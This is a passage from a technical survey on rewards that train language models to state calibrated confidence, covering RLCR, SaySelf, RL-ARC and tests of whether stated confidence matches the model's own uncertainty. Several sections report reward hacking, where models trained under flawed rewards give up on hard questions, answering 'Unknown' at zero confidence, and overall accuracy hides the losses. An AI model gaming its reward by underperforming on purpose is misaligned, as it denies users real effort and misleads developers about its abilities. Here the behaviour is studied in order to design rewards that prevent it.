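G(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p).

The model has a reason to answer as well as it can if G never falls as p rises. The slope of G is

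G′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p)].

The term in square brackets is 0 for any smooth reward under which the truthful number is the best report. This leaves G′(p) = f(p) − g(p), so a right answer has to earn at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. A reward for truthful confidence also has f rising and g falling as c increases. If f is at least g at zero confidence, it is therefore at least g everywhere. The only condition to add to those for truthfulness is

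f(0) ≥ g(0).

Tan and colleagues point out that a model can exploit a reward that fails this test without giving up completely, by making a proper attempt only some of the time and writing gibberish otherwise. For example, if a model with an 80% chance of being right makes a proper attempt half of the time, its chance of being right falls to 40%, and it is perfectly calibrated if it states 0.4. But a truthful reward makes G a curve that bends upwards, so its highest point between 0 and p is always at one of the two ends. So for any single question, the best policy is either to make a full effort or to give up entirely.

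Giving up with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under every reward in the table, so it pays whenever the honest reward is negative.

| Reward | If right, f(c) | If wrong, g(c) | Honest reward at p = 0.4 | Giving up pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | never |
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.24 | p is below 1 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.16 | never |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.08 | p is below 0.5 |
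| Logarithmic rule plus 1 if right | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −0.27 | p is below 0.648 |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.09 | never |

A developer who wants better calibration might think of doubling the Brier term. The honest reward then becomes

G(p) = p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p,

which is negative whenever p is below one half. At zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails. The curve falls until p reaches 0.25 and then rises, but it doesn't get back to 0 until p is 0.5. For a question with p = 0.4, a slightly better attempt earns slightly more, yet giving up earns more than either.

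The condition holds only if the Brier term's weight is at most 1, and RLCR uses exactly 1. At this weight, the incentive to improve on very hard questions is weak. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 5% adds 0.0025 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under a correctness-only reward.

### Where hacking occurred and where it did not

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with each of these rewards on two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The table gives accuracy after training on each set for some of the difficulty levels they report.

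| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier term doubled | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Logarithmic plus 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

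On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern if the model gives up mainly on questions it is unlikely to get right. Late in training, some outputs were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic reward, which favors giving up on more questions, did more damage. Overall accuracy can hide such selective hacking, because gains on easy questions can offset the losses on hard ones.

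The theory fits the other datasets less well. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to nearly zero even on the easy problems, although the model trained on correctness alone solved 53% of them. On BigMath's hard problems, where accuracy was only 32%, doubling the Brier term did no visible harm. On the ordinary HotpotQA, neither hackable reward lowered accuracy much.

One possible explanation is that a model learns to attempt problems or give up partly as a general habit. Honest attempts get more reward than giving up on most BigMath problems, since the model solves 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the medium ones, and this may keep it trying on the rest. On DeepMath, accuracy was not much above one half at any difficulty level and was probably lower at the start of training, so giving up may have initially got more reward than trying on almost all problems. On the modified HotpotQA, the model could detect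 when a paragraph was missing, which would make it easier to give up selectively. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

Damani and colleagues earlier trained their 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic reward and found no sign of hacking. The model reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% when trained with RLCR. But two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one key paragraph, while every test question included both, so a model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing would still have done well on the test. The experiment does rule out a total collapse like the one in the prediction task with five options.

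The rewards that satisfy the condition mostly kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level. The clearest exception is the Brier–log hybrid on DeepMath, where accuracy on easy problems was 33.1% instead of 53.1%. A model never gains by giving up under this reward, so something else in training must have lowered accuracy.

The logarithmic rule can also be made safe. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight from 1 to 1/ln 202, about 0.19, and used a confidence scale that starts at 1/202 instead of 0. At that lowest confidence, a right answer still scores slightly higher than a wrong one (0 versus about −0.001). Accuracy stayed close to the level reached with a correctness-only reward on all four datasets.

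A developer may want the model to give up when, for example, a speculative answer could mislead someone. Tan and colleagues propose a reward that allows this below a chosen threshold τ, by subtracting f(τ) from the reward for right answers and g(τ) from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to RLCR, this makes the expected reward for answering with honest confidence p equal to (p − τ)², while giving up with zero confidence earns τ². Giving up therefore earns more until p reaches 2τ, so a developer who wants attempts to begin at 50% has to set τ to 0.25. That setting is equivalent to doubling the Brier term, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

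### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Some rewards that satisfy the condition penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. RLCR penalizes the two equally. If p is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under the Brier–log hybrid, stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. A reward that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-4 penalizes underconfidence more, since stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.018 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.024.

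The truthful number is still the only best report under all three rewards, and a model that always found it would behave identically under each. The differences matter when limited capacity or imperfect training makes the model miss it. Tan and colleagues arrange the rewards on a range, with the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end, RLCR in the middle and the Brier–log hybrid at the underconfident end. A family of rewards with an adjustable constant fills each half, and as the constant grows, each family approaches the reward at its end of the range.

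The trained models mostly followed this order. On BigMath, the correctness-only model was the most overconfident and Overconfidence-1000 slightly less so, while the models trained with RLCR's reward and with the hybrid reward were both well calibrated. The trend was similar for other datasets and for two other small models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many outputs had an invalid format. A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence could choose a reward towards the underconfident end, but the hybrid's loss of accuracy on DeepMath is a reason to check accuracy as well as calibration.

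### The same reward from an exam with abstentions

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model abstain. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". The model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, but when they asked it for a confidence and told it never to abstain, its ECE was 0.31. A reward with one fixed threshold only trains a model to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold, not to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

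Using many thresholds solves this problem. The bets that Tan and colleagues use to build truthful rewards come from a quiz that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe in *Nature* (2026). The quiz pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering pays only if p is above t. Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below c and abstaining from the rest. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the total for a right answer is

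∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²,

and the total for a wrong answer is

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are exactly RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. The reward therefore measures how well the model would do for users who tolerate different amounts of risk. The quizzes also show why the model can't hack the reward. A model that gives up and states a confidence of 0 abstains from every quiz and earns nothing. A model that states its true confidence enters only the quizzes in which it expects to gain, and it expects to gain more from each one if it has a better chance of being right.

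The weights determine which users count most. If all the quizzes have the same weight, an answer with confidence c earns c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, which is the Brier–log hybrid. This reward penalizes overconfidence heavily because a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 0.99. RLCR's weights shrink those losses. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that satisfies their conditions is a weighted sum of such quiz scores, plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers that is no larger than the first.

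### Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on these quizzes. They first tried the direct approach of drawing a threshold at random for each training example, stating it in the prompt with the scoring rule, and letting Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer or abstain.

This did not work. When Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the threshold in the prompt hardly affected how often it abstained. The model abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and was still overconfident at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from sampling a different threshold each time. The very large penalties on a few examples with thresholds near 1 may also have contributed.

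They then had the model state its confidence instead and averaged the reward over all thresholds. To keep the rewards bounded, they rescaled the quiz so that it gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Averaged over evenly spread thresholds, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward derived differently. A second version weighted thresholds near 0 and 1 more heavily, which produces a logarithmic reward. It clips the confidence at both ends, and at the lowest confidence right and wrong answers both earn 0, so the model gains nothing by giving up there either.

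A third method does not require the model to state a number. PPO already trains a second network to predict the expected reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, that prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues used the prediction at the last token of the output as the confidence.

They trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME. The table gives a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp bin edges.

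| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 |
| RLCR's reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 |
| Logarithmic version | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 0.179 |
| PPO's second network | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 |

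RLCR's reward did not reduce accuracy here, and it made stated confidence far more informative. The model achieved a Brier score of 0.161 (lower is better), compared with the 0.239 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. On the easier AIME problems of 2024, the same model had a smoothed ECE of 0.032 and an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 0.223 and 70.5% for the correctness-only model.

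Wu and colleagues conclude that a small model can surpass frontier models at quantifying its uncertainty. On BeyondAIME, the small model was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5's calibration error was slightly lower. The comparison also favours the small model, which had trained on thousands of mathematics problems with this reward, while GPT-5 received only a prompt. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doesn't depend directly on accuracy, but it does depend on the mix of questions. A weaker model may find many of the problems clearly too hard, which makes its errors easier to spot.

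PPO's second network had the best calibration error and Brier score, although nobody had trained the model to state its confidence. A developer with access to this network may not need a stated number for a fixed domain. But a stated number is easier for users to read and can apply to parts of an answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a written solution. They had no labels for individual steps, so they combined the step confidences into one number and rewarded it according to whether the final answer was correct. They tried using the product of the confidences and using the lowest one. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% each, the product is about 11%, which looks reasonable even though every step is overconfident. If the lowest confidence is used instead, at least one step has to fall to about 11% to give the same result.

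Taking the lowest confidence worked better than taking the product for judging individual steps. With GPT-5 as the judge of whether each step was correct, the lowest gave an AUROC of 0.788 and a smoothed ECE of 0.258, while the product gave 0.741 and 0.311. The original model had 0.617 and 0.456. So training on final answers alone taught the model something about where its solutions were weak, though its confidence in single steps was still poorly calibrated.

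The model trained with RLCR's reward on mathematics also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its smoothed ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. PPO's second network had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.734, but its calibration error was 0.665. The RLCR model's calibration error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. They say the result proves calibration can be learned independently of factual knowledge. The higher AUROC supports part of that claim, but the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.341. Stating 6% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.055, which is better.

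## How rationales are trained and what they add to calibration

A model that explains its confidence writes reasoning to work towards an answer and a rationale to explain why that answer might be wrong. In RLCR's format, the reasoning comes before the answer, and the rationale comes between the answer and the confidence. Each token can depend only on the text before it, so the rationale can change the confidence but not the answer.

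RLCR's reward depends on the answer, the stated confidence and the format, but not on the content of the rationale. Damani and colleagues steer the content with instructions. Their HotpotQA prompt tells the model to point out where its thinking could be wrong, be specific, mention approaches that might lead to other answers, and say so if it can't find more doubts. Training then makes a rationale more likely if the outputs that contain it tend to score well. A model could learn to write useful rationales this way, or just filler before a well-chosen confidence number. SaySelf, an earlier method, gives the model written rationales to imitate.

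### SaySelf: doubts drawn from a hundred samples

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, presented at the EMNLP 2024 conference, built their training data from disagreements among a model's own answers. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 90,000 HotpotQA questions, and processed each question in five steps:

1. The model answers the question 100 times, with its reasoning, at a setting that makes the samples varied.
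2. A second model measures how similar the responses are in meaning and groups the similar ones into clusters. Xu and colleagues pick one response at random from each cluster.
3. A program checks whether each picked response contains the reference answer. If none does, the question is left out of the training data.
4. The correct response becomes the one to imitate. Its cluster's share of the 100 samples, multiplied by ten and rounded, becomes the confidence.
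5. GPT-4 compares the picked responses and writes one to three sentences, in the first person, on what the model is unsure about.

The trained model will write its rationale after a single response, so the prompt forbids GPT-4 from mentioning other responses or revealing which one is correct.

One example in the prompt asks which actor is married to an actress in the film *Sky High*. The correct response, which names Kelly Preston and her husband John Travolta, makes up 6% of the samples. Wrong responses naming Kristen Bell and Kelly Clarkson make up 33% and 17%. The example rationale expresses doubt about the actress and identifies her as probably Bell. By the rule in step 4, the confidence would be 1 out of 10. The model would therefore learn to answer "John Travolta", explain that another actress is more likely, and state low confidence. This is odd for a model that is supposed to give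 its best answer, and it happens because the model is always trained to imitate the correct response, however rarely it produces that response itself.

Write e for the rationale, with x, z, a and c again standing for the question, reasoning, answer and confidence. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the sum over all examples of

log P(z, a | x) + log P(e | x, z, a) + log P(c | x, z, a, e).

The model learns to write the rationale given the answer, and the confidence score given both. Once trained, it needs only one output per question, whereas self-consistency needs many.

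The supervised data excludes questions that the model never answered correctly, so every confidence in it, even a low one, accompanies a right answer. This filter is looser than the one that spoiled Cacioli's registered experiment, because one small cluster with a right answer is enough to keep a question.

Xu and colleagues found that the supervised model's confidence varied too little, so they trained it further with PPO. The reward was 1 − 2(y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. Training now included wrong answers and penalized confidence in them. A model could get the full reward by answering wrongly with zero confidence, but that didn't happen here. Accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower with PPO (35.9%) than without it (37.1%).

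The finished model also stated lower confidence on questions that have no answer. On a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, its average confidence was 0.74 on the answerable ones and 0.50 on the others, the widest gap of the seven methods tested. But an average of 0.50 is still far too high for questions that can't be answered.

### What SaySelf's comparisons show

Xu and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the method removed. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over all six test datasets, including HotpotQA. "Error" is what the paper calls ECE.

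| Version | Error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Error, six datasets | AUROC, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SaySelf | 0.356 | 0.716 | 0.341 | 0.666 |
| Without PPO | 0.370 | 0.652 | 0.365 | 0.597 |
| Without rationales | 0.375 | 0.493 | 0.403 | 0.484 |
| Supervised stage on answers alone | 0.506 | 0.526 | 0.433 | 0.577 |
| Linear reward in PPO | 0.613 | 0.514 | 0.415 | 0.508 |

SaySelf's formula for "ECE" has no bins, so it computes the mean absolute error, which favours rounding every confidence to 0 or 1. Unless the evaluation code departs from the formula, the reported errors are weak evidence of calibration. On HotpotQA, a model that gave SaySelf's answers and stated 0% every time would have an error of 0.359, almost the same as SaySelf's 0.356. On HaluEval, where SaySelf was right 84% of the time, stating 100% every time would give an error of 0.158, well below SaySelf's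 0.266.

AUROC doesn't have this problem. Its average falls from 0.666 to 0.484 without rationales, but something else probably went wrong in that version, so the comparison can't show how much the rationales contributed. The version without rationales scored below 0.5 on all six datasets, which means its confidence was slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones. It also did worse than the version whose supervised stage taught it nothing about confidence. Losing the benefit of rationales should not make training on confidence numbers worse than no confidence training.

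The linear reward, which adds c for a right answer and subtracts c for a wrong one, also left AUROC near chance. A model that maximized this reward would round its confidence to 0 or 1, which would still separate many right answers from wrong ones. The trained model instead seems to have stated full confidence on nearly every question. Its error on HotpotQA was 0.613, close to the 0.628 it would have scored by always stating 100%. Because it was right on only 37% of the questions, it would have received a higher reward by always stating 0.

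### When text before the answer does harm

Training on explanations can also make a model worse. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment analysis and working out what a pronoun refers to. For each task, they trained one model on the answers alone and another on reasoning followed by the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning, and they kept only reasoning that led to the right answer. They call this reasoning a rationale, but it doesn't discuss uncertainty.

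Training on the reasoning lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four mathematics sets. Calibration improved on 12 tasks. On the five where it improved most, average ECE was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training on reasoning. The evidence that rationales harm calibration comes from a minority of tasks, mainly those where accuracy fell most.

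Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the 18 results:

improvement in ECE = 0.748 × (gain in accuracy) + 0.046.

The correlation was 0.97, and on the fitted line, reasoning worsens calibration when it lowers accuracy by more than about six points. Much of the relationship may be simple arithmetic. An overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises, as on HotpotQA, and if its confidence stays the same, ECE falls one point for each point of accuracy gained, giving a slope of 1.

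To find out why reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the model trained only on answers got right and the model trained on reasoning got wrong. The reasoning was illogical in 57% of cases, missed the point of the question in 18%, and only restated the problem in 23%. In one question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch television, and the model had to identify who wakes up late. It generated the explanation that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and answered "Hunter". When Zhu and colleagues trained models on meaningless filler of the same length as the reasoning, the drop in accuracy disappeared, so the harm came from the content of the reasoning and not from the extra tokens.

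None of this applies directly to SaySelf or RLCR, where the rationale comes after the answer and so can't spoil it. Zhu and colleagues also never asked a model to state its confidence. They sampled ten answers and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common one. No part of their training rewarded calibration, and all the reasoning in their data supported its answer, whereas a rationale about uncertainty has to give reasons to doubt the answer. But the finding that a small model can learn the form of an explanation without its substance does carry over. SaySelf's supervised stage runs this risk because it trains a 7-billion-parameter model on text by GPT-4.

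### RL-ARC: a second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, kept RLCR's rationale and asked the model for one number for its confidence in the answer and another for its confidence that the reasoning is correct. They were concerned that a model can reach an answer through flawed reasoning and still be sure of it.

Write c for the answer confidence and r for the reasoning confidence. With the weights that Lee and Lee use, the reward is

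1 − (1 − c)² − 0.4(c − r)² if the answer is right, and
−c² − 0.15r² if it is wrong.

This is RLCR's reward with a penalty for any gap between the two numbers after a right answer, and a penalty for high reasoning confidence after a wrong one. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

2pc − c² − 0.4p(c − r)² − 0.15(1 − p)r².

Setting both slopes to zero gives the best pair of numbers:

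r = c × 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.15(1 − p)),
c = p − 0.4p(c − r).

At p = 0.6, the reward is highest when the answer confidence is about 0.57 and the reasoning confidence is about 0.46. At p = 0.9, the best values are 0.89 and 0.85. The best answer confidence is therefore slightly below p, by less than three percentage points at any p. The model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the best honest report gets an average reward of p × c, which is positive, while a deliberately wrong answer gets at most 0.

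No term in the reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. The best value of r depends only on p, so a model that maximized this reward would use r as a second, lower version of its answer confidence. A flaw in the reasoning would affect r only if it also made the answer less likely to be right.

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on six mathematics sets and six sets of other questions. The table compares their results with those of RLCR, which they trained with the same settings.

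| Model and method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
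| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE in all six comparisons and higher accuracy as well. AUROC improved clearly only for Qwen3-8B, so for the other two models the calibration gain came mostly from a better overall level of confidence.

In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among its answers, which kept the same mix of confidences but broke their link to individual answers. On the non-mathematical sets, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. Lee and Lee point out that, because shuffling made the scores worse, the mix can't explain the whole gain. But RLCR's unshuffled confidences scored 0.20 and 0.28 on the same sets, slightly worse than RL-ARC's shuffled ones. Much of RL-ARC's advantage over RLCR must therefore come from a better mix of high and low confidences rather than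 better judgement of individual answers.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with each penalty alone. ECE on the non-mathematical sets was 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers and 0.21 with only the penalty on the gap, which is about the same as RLCR's 0.20. In theory, neither penalty alone should change the answer confidence. The model can avoid the first by setting r to 0 and the second by setting r equal to c, and in both cases the best c is still p. The improvement from the penalty on wrong answers must therefore come from the way training proceeds. The penalty may teach the model to write low numbers after doubtful reasoning, and the answer confidence may follow because the model writes the two numbers close together. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Across six settings of the two weights, ECE on these sets ranged from 0.16 to 0.20, and the heaviest penalty on wrong answers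 gave 0.19.

Lee and Lee also report that the reasoning confidence became better calibrated. They measured this by having a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. That is close to judging whether the answer was right, so the result is weak evidence that the trained model can assess its reasoning separately from its answer.

### How much the number depends on the rationale

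Another way to study the rationale is to keep the answer fixed and have the model write several rationales. Damani and colleagues did this with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA and averaged the resulting confidences. The Brier score over seven datasets improved only modestly as they added rationales.

A short identity shows why. If K rationales for one answer lead to confidences c₁ to c_K with average c̄, then

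(1/K) Σ (cᵢ − y)² = (c̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ (cᵢ − c̄)².

The left side is the average Brier score from using one rationale, and the first term on the right is the Brier score from using the average confidence. The gain from averaging is therefore exactly the variance of the confidences. If three rationales lead to confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, averaging them lowers the Brier score by 0.0067. In the experiment, the confidences varied little for most questions, so averaging could help only a little, and each extra rationale takes more than a hundred tokens.

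Low variance is desirable in a confidence estimate, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, since a model that always writes 95% has no variance. Variance may be low because the rationales all contain the same doubts, or because the stated confidence hardly depends on their content.

The mathematics experiments suggest that the content of rationales matters. Damani and colleagues found that the model trained on mathematics with RLCR alone wrote generic rationales that rarely mentioned particular solution steps, so they added the supervised stage with DeepSeek-R1's rationales. DeepSeek-R1 had to go through each solution step by step and gave no confidence scores. The model therefore learned only how to check solutions from this stage, and had to learn to score its confidence from RLCR afterwards. AUROC still rose in mathematics and on five non-mathematical datasets, where it went from 0.60 to 0.66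 and ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

Better rationales are the most obvious explanation, though the supervised stage may also have taught the model other things. The stage also lowered accuracy on the non-mathematical datasets to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% for the original model. Damani and colleagues suspect that it made the model forget some of what it knew.

### The share of the reward and the share of the text

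RLCR differs from correctness-only training in both its reward and its rationale. To separate the effects of the two, Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA-trained models with and without a rationale. They told the RLCR model to skip the rationale and gave the correctness-only model the prompt that asks for one.

| Reward in training | Rationale | Tokens, HotpotQA | Brier score | ECE | Tokens, six other datasets | Brier score | ECE |
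|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 179 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 221 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. On HotpotQA, ECE falls by 0.34 from the bottom row to the top. Changing the reward first lowers it by 0.28, and adding the rationale lowers it by another 0.06. In the opposite order, the rationale lowers it by 0.03 and the reward by 0.31. The reward therefore accounts for 80% to 90% of the improvement on HotpotQA, compared with 70% to 80% on the other datasets, so the rationale matters somewhat more on unfamiliar questions. Asking a model trained only for correctness to discuss its doubts more than doubles the length of its output on HotpotQA and barely changes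 its calibration.

The rationale looks more valuable when the model's scores are compared with those from stating the same confidence for every answer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model without a rationale had a Brier score of 0.23, and it would have scored 0.236 by always stating its overall accuracy. With a rationale it scored 0.21, against 0.235 for the constant. On the other datasets, it scored 0.26 without a rationale, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%, and 0.21 with one. So the reward accounts for most of the drop in confidence to a realistic level, but the model's stated confidence scores much better than a constant only when it also writes the rationale.

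This probably overstates what the rationale contributes. The RLCR model had written a rationale in every training example, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar instruction to skip it. The proper comparison would be with a second model trained on the same reward without rationales. The *Rewarding Doubt* models learned to give informative confidence scores without writing either reasoning or a rationale. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the rationale's content from that of the extra computation its 136 tokens allow. Applying Zhu and colleagues' test with meaningless filler to text about uncertainty could separate the two.

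## Whether the number reports the model's own uncertainty

RLCR and most other training methods compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answer is right. Stated confidence can also be compared with the model's own uncertainty about that answer, and it is faithful if the two match. Confidence can be calibrated without being faithful, and vice versa.

The earlier model A gave 100 answers, got 60 right and stated 0.6 every time. If asked each question many more times, it might always repeat its answer on 50 questions and repeat it only 20% of the time on the other 50. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but on every question it would differ by 40 percentage points from how often the model repeats its answer. Another model might repeat all 100 of its answers every time, state 100% confidence and also get 60 right. Its stated confidence would match its own certainty exactly,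 but its ECE would be 0.40.

### What the word "dishonest" assumes

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty. They call errors made with genuine confidence "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. On this view, the model that is always certain makes 40 errors without being dishonest.

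Model A could more reasonably be called dishonest, because it states the same 0.6 for answers it would always repeat and for answers it would usually change. But this assumes that the number is a claim about each particular answer, since 0.6 is true as a statement of the model's average accuracy. It also assumes that the model has a more specific state of uncertainty that could have affected what it wrote. If nothing in its computation distinguished the two groups of questions, 0.6 would be uninformative, but the model would have nothing to misreport. In people, dishonesty also implies an intention to mislead, and a gap between a model's stated confidence and its repeated answers is not evidence of that intention. "Unfaithful" is the safer word because it means only that the two don't match.

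Yona and colleagues think faithfulness is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because a model's confidence often doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results on factual questions. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the figure would still be about 28%. If the model states its uncertainty instead, it can give all of these answers, and the reader can decide which to check.

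Yona and colleagues also argue that a model's uncertainty can in principle be computed from its weights, whereas the truth about an obscure fact may not be stored there. That makes faithful confidence possible, but training won't necessarily produce it. They warn that a model could learn a simple rule, such as always hedging about rare names, and appear faithful without using its internal state.

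### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

The standard test of faithfulness needs only the model's outputs. Researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the new answers contradict the original answer:

model's own confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the original.

If the question is when Barack Obama was born, "1961" and "August 4, 1961" don't contradict each other, so they count as agreement. The researchers then estimate how decisive the original answer sounds, defined as how likely a reader would think it is to be correct from the wording alone. A second language model usually makes this estimate. "I'm 90% sure" should get about 0.9, and a flat assertion close to 1. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between its decisiveness and the model's own confidence.

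A plain average of this score would favour a model that rarely changes its answers and always sounds certain. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) therefore groups answers by the model's own confidence, averages faithfulness within each group, and gives every group equal weight. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses ten groups and leaves out questions the model declined to answer.

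A perfectly faithful model has a cMFG of 1. Both papers describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has no relation to its confidence, but this is true only if the model always sounds completely certain or completely uncertain. Suppose the answers cover all confidence levels evenly and the model words every answer with the same decisiveness d. Its score is then

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2,

which is 0.5 for d = 1, 0.66 for d = 0.8 and 0.75 for d = 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and conclude that their wording is weakly aligned with their confidence. A model that sounded 80% sure of everything would also score in that range, so the scores alone don't show any alignment.

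Reasoning models are harder to test because their confidence can change many times before they reach an answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of each reasoning step with three estimates of the model's confidence in it. The first combines hidden states with token probabilities, the second uses token probabilities alone, and the third counts how many of ten continuations sampled from the same point are consistent with the original step. The table gives cMFG* scores for two models, averaged over five datasets. cMFG* is a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence the model shows, so the two scores are not comparable.

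| Source of the estimate | Confidence, DeepSeek-R1-8B | cMFG*, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Confidence, QwQ-32B | cMFG*, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Repeated samples | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

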